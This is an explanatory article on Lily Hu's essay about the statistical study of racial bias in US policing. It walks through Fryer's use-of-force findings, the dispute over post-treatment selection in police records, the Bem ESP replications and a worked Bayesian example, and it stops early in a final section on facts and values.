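# Lily Hu on race, policing and the limits of social science

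## What is the essay about, and which study prompted it?

*Race, Policing, and the Limits of Social Science*, an essay by the philosopher Lily Hu, appeared in the American magazine Boston Review in May 2021. It concerns statistical research on racial bias in US policing. Hu argues that data cannot show whether such bias exists until a researcher has made assumptions about race and policing, and that those assumptions need as much defence as any other claim about the social world. Hu adds that a reader may sometimes be right to reject a study's methods because its conclusion is not credible.

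Boston Review also printed the essay as "The Limits of Social Science" in its issue *Uncertainty*. Hu was a doctoral candidate at Harvard when the essay appeared. The biography for Hu's later talk *Equality, Identity, and Causality* lists two Harvard doctorates from 2022, one in philosophy, on causation in the social world, and one in applied mathematics, on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decision rules treat groups of people justly. Hu now teaches philosophy at Yale.

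### Disparity, causal effect and discrimination

Public debate about race and policing often confuses three ideas. A racial disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. The causal effect of race is how much an outcome would change if a person's race, or the race others perceive them to be, were different. Racial discrimination is wrongful treatment on the basis of race.

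Suppose that officers in a city use force in 3 percent of their stops of Black people and 2 percent of their stops of white people, a disparity of one percentage point. Suppose also that officers use force in 4 percent of night stops and 1 percent of day stops, whatever the person's race, and that two-thirds of the stops of Black people happen at night but only one-third of the stops of white people do. The time of day then accounts for the whole disparity. If nothing else distinguishes the stops, race has no causal effect on what officers do once a stop has begun.

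Statisticians call the hour in this example a confounder because it is correlated with race and also influences the use of force. A simple way to adjust for it is to compare night stops with other night stops and day stops with other day stops. An observational study, in which the researcher doesn't assign anyone to a condition, needs such adjustment because the groups may differ in many ways besides race. In a randomised experiment, chance makes the groups alike on average.

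An adjusted difference of zero does not settle whether the city discriminates. If its commanders send night patrols to Black neighbourhoods because of who lives there, the residents still have a complaint. Conversely, an officer looking for a robber whom a witness described as white may stop a man partly because he is white, and few people would call that stop wrongful. Many social scientists nonetheless equate discrimination with some causal effect of race. Hu disputes this, arguing that deciding whether two people received similar treatment already requires a normative judgment about which similarities ought to count.

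The economist Roland Fryer, whose work prompted the essay, set out the statistical problem in *Reconciling Results on Racial Differences in Police Shootings* (2018). Let Y¹ be the outcome for a person if Black and Y⁰ the outcome for the same person if white, and let E stand for an average. In slightly fuller notation than Fryer's, the observed gap between the groups is

E[Y¹ | Black] − E[Y⁰ | white] = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | Black] + (E[Y⁰ | Black] − E[Y⁰ | white]).

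The first term on the right is the race effect. The bracket is what Fryer calls the selection effect, the gap that would remain if race made no difference to anyone's treatment. In the invented city, the race effect is zero and the selection effect is one percentage point. Only the left-hand side is observable, since nobody sees how an encounter would have gone if the person's race were different. A regression, the standard way to adjust for many factors at once, recovers the race effect if race is "as good as randomly assigned" among people who share the same recorded features. Fryer describes the race effect as the "holy grail" of this research, which researchers all try to estimate but have not fully succeeded in estimating.

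### Fryer's study

Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016) reported large racial differences in lower-level force but none in police shootings. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated it as a working paper in July 2016, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2019. Hu opens with Fryer's remark that the finding on shootings was the "most surprising result of my career".

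Fryer used four datasets. One holds about five million stops that New York officers recorded between 2003 and 2013 under the city's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, with details of any force used, from a hand on the body to a baton. Another is the Police-Public Contact Survey, a national survey in which civilians describe their own dealings with the police. For a third, on shootings, Fryer's team read police narratives and coded 1,316 incidents from ten places: Houston, Austin, Dallas, six Florida counties and Los Angeles County. These were all the times an officer fired at a civilian, whether or not the shot hit, so Hu's summary that Black and Hispanic people were no more likely to be "shot to death" is slightly off.

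Records of shootings alone cannot show whom officers shoot at more readily, because they leave out encounters in which an officer could have fired but did not. Fryer built the fourth dataset to cover such encounters. It is a random sample of Houston arrests for offences such as resisting arrest or assaulting an officer, in which lethal force was more likely to have been justifiable. Coding one arrest report took 30 to 45 minutes.

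In the January 2018 revision, Fryer found clear racial differences in lower-level force. Officers in New York used some force in 15.3 percent of stops of white people, and Black people were 53 percent more likely to experience it. That gap changed little after adjusting for the person's age and sex, the circumstances of the stop and the civilian's behaviour, but it fell to about 18 percent when he compared stops within the same precinct and allowed for differences between years. In stops where officers made no arrest, found no weapon or contraband and recorded that the civilian fully complied, Black people were still 21 percent more likely to experience force. In the survey, where reports of force were much rarer, the adjusted odds of reporting force were about 2.8 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents.

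The main shooting analysis compared the Houston shootings with the sampled arrests. It adjusted for characteristics of the suspect and the officers, the circumstances of the encounter, the suspect's weapon and the year. After these adjustments, Black suspects were 27.4 percent less likely to be shot at than suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fryer also compared the shootings with about 4,500 incidents in which Houston officers had fired a taser, and again found no sign that officers shot Black suspects more readily.

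These percentages don't show how often police shoot, because Fryer combined all the available Houston shootings with only a small fraction of the arrests. As a result, 46 percent of the white people in the combined data had been shot at by police. The data can show whether Black people make up a larger share of the shootings than of the arrests, but how reliable that comparison is depends on how well the arrests represent dangerous encounters.

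The estimate is also imprecise. In the July 2016 version of Fryer's paper, which Hu links to, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.924 (1 would mean no difference), with a standard error of 0.417. The usual calculation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.4 to 2.2. The Houston data were compatible with odds for Black suspects less than half or more than twice those for white suspects, so failing to detect a difference is far from showing that there is none.

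Fryer acknowledged many of the study's limits. The police departments had chosen to share their records, which he compared to studying labour market discrimination using only firms willing to hand over their personnel files. Officers may distort their reports, as they did when they described Laquan McDonald, a Chicago teenager, as lunging with a knife, though video showed him walking away. Researchers cannot randomly assign race. Almost all the results concern what happens after an encounter has begun, so they could miss large racial differences in who has such encounters. Fryer thought the overall pattern most consistent with a police force in which some officers prefer to use force on Black people but hold back from shooting because a wrongful shooting would have such serious consequences for them. He called this reading "in no way proof" of discrimination, but also claimed that the data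 support the absence of discrimination in shootings more strongly than they support any explanation of the differences in lower-level force.

Hu singles out a remark near the end of the paper, where Fryer wrote that racial differences in lower-level force may be "simply a distraction" and that movements such as Black Lives Matter "should seek solutions within their own communities". Hu does not mention the next paragraph, in which Fryer called it "much more troubling" that frequent non-lethal force may teach Black people to see the world as discriminatory and discourage them from investing in education. A page earlier, Fryer had recommended that police departments punish the misuse of lower-level force. The remark is dismissive, but it does not fit well with the rest of the conclusion.

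### Where the finding stands

The most direct scholarly challenge came from two economists, Durlauf and Heckman (2020), whose *Comment on "An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force"* appeared in the journal that had published the study and focused on the shootings. They judged that the paper offers no credible evidence on "the presence or absence of discrimination", and so gives no reason to conclude that discrimination is absent. Fryer (2020), in *A Response to Steven Durlauf and James Heckman*, grouped their objections into three: that the method cannot support claims about discrimination either way, that police contact with civilians should itself be modeled, and that police narratives are unreliable. All three expand on caveats in the original paper, and the dispute is over how much of its headline finding holds given those caveats.

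In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) tried to measure how much the missing encounters matter, using arrests in Chicago and Seattle. They estimated that Black people made up 56 percent of those whom police arrested but only about 49 percent of those whom some officer would have arrested. If officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, arrest records include more encounters that were unlikely to turn violent, which makes the rate of force per arrest misleadingly low for Black people. Correcting for this doubled the racial gap in force, from 0.55 to 1.1 percentage points. They then applied a similar proportional correction to Fryer's shooting estimates, which shrank the apparent advantage of Black suspects but did not reverse it. This assumes that selection works much the same way in Fryer's cities as in Chicago and Seattle,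 which nobody has established.

In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) found a substantial racial disparity in lower-level police force in New York once they allowed for plausible discrimination in stops. They also found that inferring discrimination by officers from this disparity is fragile. The inference fails if, within the same patrol conditions, some encounters were modestly more likely than others to involve a minority civilian and officers used force more readily in those encounters.

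Hoekstra and Sloan's *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?* (2020) avoids some of these difficulties with a different design, which compares officers by race. It uses data on more than two million emergency calls in two cities where officers had no say in which calls they answered. White officers used force 60 percent more than Black officers and used gun force twice as often. This makes it harder to believe that police shootings depend only on what suspects do, though it doesn't show that officers treat Black and white civilians differently.

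Fryer's shooting result therefore shows only that he did not find a racial difference in records from one large city, and it depends on assumptions about arrests that cannot be tested with those records. In a newspaper article quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy in *What the Data Do and Don't Say about Policing and Race*, Fryer called the work "widely misrepresented and misused" by people on both sides of politics.

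### What Hu thinks the critics missed

Hu sorts most of the early criticism into two kinds. Some critics looked for a technical failure, such as bad data, a mathematical mistake or an unsuitable statistical procedure. Others attacked the researcher's standing, saying that economists are not experts on police shootings and that the profession leans conservative. Hu grants that science does go wrong in both ways, and mentions a spreadsheet error in a well-known paper on public debt and the oil company money behind studies denying climate change. But Hu argues that both kinds of critic have a false picture of ordinary research. The first kind assumes a method is sound unless someone finds an internal error, while the second assumes its validity depends wholly on outside interests.

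Some of the critics do not fit neatly into either kind. In *On Arrest Filters and Empirical Inferences*, Sethi examined how Fryer had combined a pool of Houston arrests with a pool of shootings. Whether this seemingly technical step misleads depends on how Houston officers decide whom to arrest and for what. Fryer later conceded the point, noting that officers may charge Black suspects with resisting arrest where white suspects would face a lesser charge for identical behaviour. Checking the algebra cannot show whether they do. Durlauf and Heckman are also hard to place, since in their comment they demand clarity about what the data can prove, much as Hu does.

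Hu replaces both pictures with a thesis familiar from the philosophy of science, that observations alone never lead to a conclusion. A researcher also needs a background theory that "settles what the data are evidence *of*". Hu does not use the best illustration, a set of figures in Fryer's paper. They show how over-represented Black people are, relative to three comparison groups, among the people New York police stop and the people Houston police shoot at. A value of 1 means no over-representation.

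| Comparison group | Stops in New York | Shootings in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 34 in the population | 4.23 | 4.35 |
| People arrested for felonies or misdemeanours | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| People arrested for felonies | 1.03 | 0.87 |

The stops and shootings are the same in every row. Someone who thinks arrests track criminal conduct will take the lower rows as the fair comparison and see little bias, while someone who thinks police arrest Black people too readily will say the bias in those rows is hidden in the comparison group. Fryer reaches nearly the same conclusion about stops. He says the racial differences look large if police stop people for no particular reason, but the evidence of bias is "exceedingly small" if they are trying to prevent violent crime.

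Fryer and Hu disagree about what a researcher should do next. When Fryer used the ten-location data to compute a cruder statistic from earlier work, he found that the probability of being Black, unarmed and shot by police was about six times the corresponding probability for white people. The evidence for bias disappeared after the standard economic adjustments. Fryer concluded that studies disagree because researchers differ about what counts as a valid research design. He accused those who argue from the sheer size of the disparity of "clinging to deeply held beliefs". Hu would reply that judging which design is valid also depends on beliefs about policing, including the belief that an arrest record is a fair guide to who posed a danger.

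## Can police records show whether officers use force more readily against Black people?

Hu's main example of a method that depends on beliefs about policing comes from a dispute that began in 2020. The dispute concerns the records that officers file on stops, arrests and uses of force. These records leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop. If race affects whom officers stop, the Black and white people in the records may differ in ways unrelated to how officers treat them after the stop.

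Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that this problem, known as post-treatment selection, undermines much of the research based on such records. The "treatment" is the civilian's race, and the researcher studies only people whom police stopped, though race may have affected who was stopped. Fryer's condition for a regression to recover the effect of race was that race be as good as randomly assigned. Knox and colleagues proved that this is not enough. If officers stop anyone they would not have stopped had that person been white, then under fairly mild assumptions the regression understates the effect, however well it adjusts for other factors.

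### A worked example

Suppose officers in a city see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, such as fighting, and 900 are doing something trivial, such as jaywalking. The officers stop everyone doing something serious. They also stop 300 people for trivial behaviour, all of them Black.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases: stops | 100 | 100 |
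| Serious cases: stops with force | 40 | 30 |
| Trivial cases: stops | 300 | 0 |
| Trivial cases: stops with force | 30 | 0 |
| Force per 100 stops | 17.5 | 30 |
| Force per 100 people seen | 7 | 3 |

Officers use force in 40 percent of serious stops of Black people and 30 percent of serious stops of white people. They use it in 10 percent of trivial stops of Black people. They make no trivial stops of white people, but would use force in 5 percent of them if they did. Black people fare worse at both levels of seriousness. But if officers do not record how serious each case was, a researcher sees only that they used force in 17.5 percent of stops of Black people and 30 percent of stops of white people, and may conclude that the police are biased against white people. The overall rate for Black people is lower because it includes 300 trivial stops, in which officers rarely use force.

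The true effect of race on the 400 Black people whom officers stopped depends on what the researcher imagines changing. If the stop still happens and only the officer's later perception of race is different, the effect is 10 percentage points in the serious cases and 5 points in the trivial ones, which averages 6.25 points. This is a direct effect, because it leaves out any influence that race has through the stop. But if the people in the trivial cases had been white from the start, officers would not have stopped them or used any force. The effect is then 10 points in the trivial cases too, so the average is 10.

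### The correction for New York

Knox and colleagues mainly wanted the larger figure, which includes the stop. They define it by imagining a civilian of another race in the same encounter, and they derived a simple formula for it:

effect on stopped minority civilians = recorded gap + ρ × force rate in white stops.

Here ρ (rho) is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the invented city ρ is 300/400, so the formula gives −12.5 + 0.75 × 30 = 10 points. For all stops combined, including those of white people, the method gives only upper and lower bounds.

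The method rests on four assumptions. The first is that officers record every encounter in which they use force. The second is that they never stop a white person in circumstances where they would have let a minority person pass. The third is that force is, on average, at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of the person's race as in discriminatory stops. The fourth is that, once the researcher has adjusted for recorded features, officers meet minority and white civilians in the same circumstances. Earlier studies also make this last assumption. Knox and colleagues did not try to establish it, but argued that serious problems remain even if it is true.

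The method also needs a value for ρ, which police records alone cannot supply because any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 could have produced the same data. Knox and colleagues therefore turned to two earlier studies of New York stops. Work by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implied that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32 percent of the stops of Black people. Goel, Rao and Shroff compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, and their results implied a share of at least 34 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but each figure depends on a view of what would have justified a stop.

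An uncorrected analysis of the New York stops that Fryer had studied suggests that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. The correction raises that estimate to about 56,000. The uncorrected analysis also suggests that officers would not have used 10 percent of all the force they used against Black and Hispanic civilians if the civilians had been white. The correction raises that share to 39 percent.

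This entire increase comes from the second term of the formula. The uncorrected analysis assumes that if the people in discriminatory stops had been white, officers would have used force against them as often as against the white people they did stop. The corrected analysis assumes that officers would have used no force, because they would not have made the stops. The jump from 10 to 39 percent therefore reflects the assumed share of discriminatory stops and is not evidence that officers are harsher towards Black people once a stop has begun.

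A later correction changes the two headline figures little, if at all. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in comparisons of Black and white civilians. They revised only their estimates of excess force against Black civilians per thousand encounters, and described the changes as slight. They did not mention the 56,000 or the 39 percent. If the error also affected those figures, the formula implies that they would fall no lower than about 52,000 and 36 percent. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Erratum*, had already corrected a smaller error in a figure for Hispanic civilians whom officers pushed against a wall.

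### Subset ignorability

A month after the original article appeared, Gaebler, Shroff and colleagues replied in *Deconstructing Claims of Post-Treatment Bias in Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) that the article's critique suffered from "a mathematical error". They were interested in the direct effect of race among people already in the records. Their main example was a prosecutor's decision whether to charge someone the police have arrested. The arrest comes after the officer has perceived the person's race but before the prosecutor has. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, a researcher can ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same file differently if it had described a person of another race.

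To answer that from observational data, the researcher needs an assumption called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, the decision that each would face if perceived as Black or as white must be unrelated to their actual perceived race. In symbols,

Y(z, 1) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1, for z = Black and z = white.

M = 1 means the police arrested the person, X is the recorded features, and Z is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it. Y(z, 1) is the charging decision an arrested person would face if the prosecutor perceived their race as z. The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The researcher also needs overlap, meaning that the arrested people with each combination of recorded features must include both Black and white people.

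Subset ignorability is mathematically weaker than sequential ignorability, a common assumption for two-step processes. Sequential ignorability allows race to affect arrest, but it requires that, among people with the same recorded features, actual race is unrelated to whether each person would be arrested if perceived as Black or if perceived as white. Suppose that, because of unrecorded differences in circumstances, the police arrest every Black person they meet and half of the white people, and would have made the same arrests whatever race they perceived. Suppose the prosecutor then charges everyone they arrest. Sequential ignorability fails, because officers would arrest the two groups at different rates even if they perceived everyone as the same race. Subset ignorability holds, because everyone arrested would be charged whatever their race. Knox and colleagues had treated a demanding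 set of conditions as necessary for estimating the direct effect. Gaebler and colleagues correctly showed that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

In the invented city, subset ignorability fails if officers do not record the seriousness of what people were doing. If officers had perceived the stopped Black people as white, they would have used force against 11.25 percent of them, because most were doing something trivial. Officers used force against 30 percent of the stopped white people. Recording seriousness would restore subset ignorability, but the data would then fail the overlap requirement, since there are no trivial stops of white people to compare with the 300 trivial stops of Black people.

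Gaebler and colleagues tried their approach on felony arrests in a large American city between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the cases against Black people and 50 percent of those against white people. After the researchers adjusted for the alleged offence, criminal history, location and other features of the case, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

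Prosecutors also see material that the dataset lacks, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues therefore ran a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn their result. A hidden factor as closely tied to race and charging as criminal history is would not change the sign of the estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence or the district could. Because the estimate is so close to zero, its sign matters less than how large an effect might be hidden. In a later version, they considered an extreme case in which a hidden factor was as powerful as everything in the data except the alleged offence. Allowing for such a factor could produce an estimated effect of more than 13 points.

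Gaebler and colleagues revised the paper repeatedly, and by late August 2020 Knox and colleagues were already answering four versions. The later version drops the phrase "mathematical error" and moves the comparison with the assumptions of Knox and colleagues to an appendix. It also treats post-treatment bias in such settings as a problem of omitted variables, and allows that subset ignorability may hold only approximately. The most important change is a concession that an officer's use of force is hard to study in this way, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. In June 2020 Gaebler and colleagues had written that their formal results held "unaltered" whether one person or two made the decisions.

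### Must two biases cancel?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, examined what subset ignorability would mean for police stops. If officers meet Black and white civilians in the same circumstances and never stop anyone for being white, then all stops of white civilians are for serious conduct, while stops of Black civilians are for a mixture of serious and trivial conduct. Subset ignorability can then hold only if officers are exactly as ready to use force on a jaywalker as on someone committing an assault.

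If the circumstances also differ, both the unrecorded differences and the selective stops introduce bias, and subset ignorability holds only if the two biases exactly offset each other. Knox and colleagues called this a "knife-edge" condition and saw no reason to expect it in practice. Even an experiment that randomly assigned civilians of different races to encounters could not guarantee subset ignorability, because officers would still decide whom to stop.

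This is a strong objection to using subset ignorability for police stops, but a much weaker one to the prosecutor example. If a prosecutor sees only the file, and the researcher has the whole file, then among people with identical files nothing else about the arrest can influence the charge. Both biases are zero, so subset ignorability holds without needing them to cancel by coincidence. In a police stop, however, an officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force, and the researcher may have no record of that suspicion.

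Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, showed that the quantity Knox and colleagues preferred, the average effect of race among stopped people, can have the wrong sign. It can be negative even when officers are more likely to stop Black people and also more likely to use force on them after a stop. Suppose that most of the people officers see are white, and that officers sometimes stop a person only for being white, though they more readily stop someone only for being Black. The records may still contain more people stopped only for being white, because officers see more white people. Had these people been Black, they would have avoided both the stop and any force, and in the average they can outweigh the Black people for whom the reverse is true. The assumption that officers never stop anyone for being white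 rules this case out.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the risk of force for a Black person whom officers see divided by the risk for a white person whom they see. They calculate it by multiplying the ratio of force rates in the records by a factor for how over-represented Black people are among the stops. In the invented city, the recorded ratio is 17.5/30, or about 0.58. Officers see equal numbers of each group but make four times as many Black stops as white stops, so the corrected ratio is about 0.58 × 4 = 2.3. This matches the ratio of 7 percent to 3 percent in the table.

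For New York, the recorded ratio was 1.29 and the corrected ratios ranged from 13.6 to 32.3. The corrected ratios need caution because nobody had counted the people New York officers saw. Zhao and colleagues instead used the racial make-up of the metropolitan population, or of respondents to a national survey about contact with the police. They also lacked data on visible features associated with both race and criminal activity, and acknowledged that this may have inflated the results. Anyone who thinks the general population is the wrong comparison group for police stops has the same reason to doubt these ratios.

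### Is the quarrel about plausibility?

Hu concludes that the two sides disagree about plausibility, not mathematics. This is true of what remains of the dispute, but it passes over a mathematical question, whether certain conditions are necessary or merely sufficient, which Gaebler and colleagues settled with a proof. Even so, the two teams could accept all of each other's theorems and still disagree about New York, because no theorem can show what officers leave out of their reports.

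Gaebler and colleagues supported their assumption of subset ignorability by choosing a setting in which it is relatively credible. They also checked their method on simulated data in which the arrests were discriminatory, and it recovered the true effect on charging. They then used a sensitivity analysis to test how far an omitted factor could distort their results for the real city. Yet this analysis also supports Hu, because researchers must still judge how strong an unrecorded factor could plausibly be, even if they no longer have to judge whether one exists. Gaebler and colleagues wrote in June 2020 that researchers must rely largely on "domain expertise and intuition" to make that judgment, and they drew on conversations with attorneys in the jurisdiction. Knox and colleagues also rely on outside judgment when they choose a value for ρ.

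### Designs that avoid the problem

Hu describes a double bind in which researchers must choose between plausible assumptions and plentiful data. Millions of stop records are available, but using them to measure bias requires assumptions that are hard to believe. Knox, in *Revealing racial bias*, recommends asking what new information would narrow the range of possible interpretations. For police stops, the most useful addition would be a count of the people officers see. In the invented city, officers saw 1,000 people of each race. With that count, researchers can calculate that officers used force against 7 percent of the Black people and 3 percent of the white people, even if nobody recorded how serious each case was.

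Knox and colleagues proposed collecting such counts with highway speed cameras. Researchers would take a random sample of passing cars and use the number plates to find out which drivers the police then stopped, fined, searched or used force on. The cameras would also capture most of what an officer could see before a stop, including the driver's apparent race, the speed and the condition of the car. This would reveal the total effect of race, including its effect on the stop, but would not isolate the direct effect after the stop, because the cameras would not record the officer's state of mind.

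In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used phone location data to measure the speeds of more than 220,000 rideshare drivers in Florida, whether or not the police stopped them. Compared with white drivers travelling at the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation and paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offending did not appear to explain the gap. Because the data include drivers who were not stopped, police decisions about whom to stop cannot hide the effect. However, the study concerns fines, so it is not direct evidence about the use of force.

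Researchers have found other ways around the problem. Some compare traffic stops before and after dark, when officers cannot easily see a driver's race, though this works only if the mix of drivers on the road stays the same. Hoekstra and Sloan used emergency calls that officers could not choose. In 2019, Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave prosecutors written cases in which the suspect's race was randomly varied, and found no evidence of racial bias in charging.

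None of this work settles the question for shootings. Knox and colleagues accept that a camera study would capture few shootings, if any. They consider this a small loss because they doubt that studies of rare events produce usable knowledge without a sound design.

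## Can it be rational to reject a study because of its conclusion?

Since no study has settled the question for shootings, anyone who reads Fryer's result has to decide how far to trust it. Hu calls it "a completely legitimate inferential move" to reject a study's methods because one disagrees with its results. The argument has four steps:

1. Data support a conclusion only together with assumptions.
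2. When the conclusion conflicts with something a person already believes, the person can remove the conflict by giving up either the belief or one of the assumptions.
3. A person can have better grounds for thinking the conclusion false than for thinking all the assumptions true.
4. In that case, it is rational to keep the belief and reject the method.

The second step comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a connected web. A surprising observation can conflict with the web without settling which belief should be revised. If a kitchen thermometer reads 60°C in boiling water, the cook could conclude that water boils at 60°C, but would do better to decide that the thermometer is broken. Hu adds that people's webs differ, so the same evidence can rationally lead them to revise different beliefs.

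Suppose that, given the data, a study's assumptions imply that race has no effect on police shootings. Someone who accepts the assumptions can infer that conclusion (modus ponens). Someone who is sure the conclusion is false can infer that not all the assumptions are true (modus tollens). Both inferences are valid, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to make. The essayist Gwern, in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, gives the example of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise in the sceptics' arguments against an external world. Gwern also warns that rejecting premises in this way can become "a license for fanaticism", because people can use it to protect any belief.

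### The study of extrasensory perception

As an example of scientists rejecting a study because of its conclusion, Hu cites the reaction to a 2011 paper by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell. Bem reported nine experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP), eight of them with statistically significant results. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the correct curtain only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1 percent of the time. With other pictures they did no better than chance.

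Bem had followed the ordinary rules of the field. According to Engber (2017), in *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real*, psychologists had to either accept his results and give up much of what they believed about the universe, or reject them and admit that their standard methods could not be trusted. One of the journal's reviewers did not believe in ESP but thought the paper deserved publication by the normal rules.

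The doubters then looked for the fault in Bem's study. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), which Hu links to, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that Bem's hypothesis was loose enough for many different patterns to count as a success. If the students had done better with the non-erotic pictures, or in the second half of the session, that too would have looked like ESP. They added that any claim based on data is more plausible "to the extent it is a priori more likely", which is close to Hu's third step. Gelman wrote in *I disagree with Alan Turing and Daniel Kahneman* (2014) that statistically significant patterns can be systematically misleading when any real effect is almost certainly tiny. In simulations by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, a few common research practices together raised the false-positive rate from 5 percent to more than 60 percent.

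New experiments supported the doubters. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated Bem's first experiment using a protocol that 15 proponents and 14 opponents of the ESP interpretation had agreed on. Participants guessed correctly 49.89 percent of the time. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three more studies with 26,483 participants and did not reproduce the effect either. Participants in the second study guessed slightly but significantly below chance, but the third study did not repeat this result. The researchers thought a false positive more plausible than a real anomaly, partly because no accepted theory could explain one, so the credibility of the conclusion affected how they read the data even in a careful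 replication.

The Bem case supports Hu's claim that it can be rational to reject a study because of its conclusion, but Bem's critics also said what was wrong with his method, and their diagnosis implied that stricter experiments would find nothing. If Kekecs and colleagues had found 53 percent again, that would have counted against the critics. The critics also had much broader evidence that the future does not influence the present than anyone has about how police officers decide to shoot. The closest parallel to their diagnosis in policing research is the work on post-treatment selection, which identifies a specific way police records can hide bias. A reader can doubt Fryer's result for that reason without disliking his conclusion.

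### How far should a null result move a reader?

This invented calculation, which is not Hu's, shows how the argument works when nobody is certain of anything. Suppose a study finds no sign of bias, a null result. If the method is sound, the probability of this result is 0.05 if there is bias and 0.95 if there is none. If the method is unsound, the probability is 0.5 either way.

A reader might start out 90 percent confident that bias exists and 50 percent confident that the method is sound, and treat the two as independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability of the result if that possibility is true.

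| Possibility | Starting probability | Probability of null result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, sound method | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| No bias, sound method | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Bias, unsound method | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| No bias, unsound method | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.32. The two rows with bias contribute 0.2475 of that, about 77 percent, and the two rows with a sound method contribute 0.07, about 22 percent. The reader still believes there is bias and now thinks the method is probably unsound. A second reader, who starts at 50 percent on both questions, ends near 28 percent for bias and stays at 50 percent for the method.

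Both readers are rational, since they applied the same rule to the same evidence. The first has done what Hu describes but must still become somewhat less confident in bias. Two more null results, from methods that this reader trusts equally and whose possible faults are unrelated, would lower that confidence to 56 percent and then to 33 percent. Only a reader who starts at 100 percent never has to lower it, and that reader can treat a null result only as evidence against the method.

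The figure of 0.05 applies to a study that would rarely miss real bias, but Fryer's analysis of shootings was much less precise. Suppose the odds that officers shoot at Black suspects really are 50 percent higher. A study with the standard error in Fryer's 2016 version would miss this about 85 percent of the time. If 0.85 replaces 0.05 in the table, the first reader ends up about 89 percent confident that there is bias and 63 percent confident in the method. This reader can trust the method and still believe in bias, because the result barely conflicts with that belief. Hu presents a choice between accepting the finding and rejecting the method, but when an estimate is this imprecise, a reader may not need to do either.

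### Is the null finding "patently false"?

Hu writes that to some observers the conclusion that race has no causal effect on police shootings is "simply and patently false". The essay supports this by noting that Black men are about 2.5 times as likely as white men to be killed by police, and that police in the 100 largest cities killed unarmed Black people at four times the rate of unarmed white people. If methods erase such disparities, Hu says, "so much worse for those methods".

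Other research confirms that the disparity is large. *A Patient-Centered Forensic Nursing Model of Care* (2024) notes that the figure of 2.5 refers to lifetime risk. *Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings* (March 2026) reports that over six years police fatally shot 3.54 per 100,000 Black residents and 1.40 per 100,000 white residents, a ratio of 2.52. For deaths from all police violence, *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021) gives a ratio of 3.5. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* (2021) cautions that death counts leave out everyone who survives, so they don't fully show how often officers shoot.

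All these figures are rates per resident, whereas Fryer compared people who were already in encounters with the police. A simple identity connects the two:

killings per resident = encounters per resident × killings per encounter.

Imagine a city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents. Police have 5,000 dangerous encounters with Black residents and 2,000 with white residents, and in each group they kill one person per 1,000 encounters. They kill five Black people and two white people, a population disparity of 2.5 to 1, although the rate per encounter is the same. Fryer's result is therefore compatible with the population disparity, which also appears in his own data. He wrote that such statistics, "while poignant, do not prove racial bias".

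Whether the null finding is patently false depends on what it means. The disparities and the history of racist policing are strong evidence against the claim that race makes no difference to anyone's risk of being killed by police, even by affecting where officers patrol and whom they stop. But Fryer's study did not test that claim. The disparities are compatible with the narrower claim that race makes no difference once a dangerous encounter has begun. That claim may still be wrong, but population figures cannot show that it is. Fryer invited confusion between the two claims when he wrote in 2018 that the most detailed data suggest "no bias in police shootings", without adding that he meant within encounters.

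Hu's appeal to "a cursory glance" at the statistics also fits badly with the first step of the argument. If data support a conclusion only when combined with assumptions, the same is true of raw disparities. Hu does supply some background, mainly the long record of overt racism in policing. Given that background, the figures make it very likely that race has an effect somewhere in the process, but reaching that conclusion requires more interpretation than a cursory glance involves.

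### Facts, values and protest

Hu calls statistical analysis "inescapably norm-laden" and argues for this by combining a claim about facts, a claim about values and a claim about who has the best evidence.

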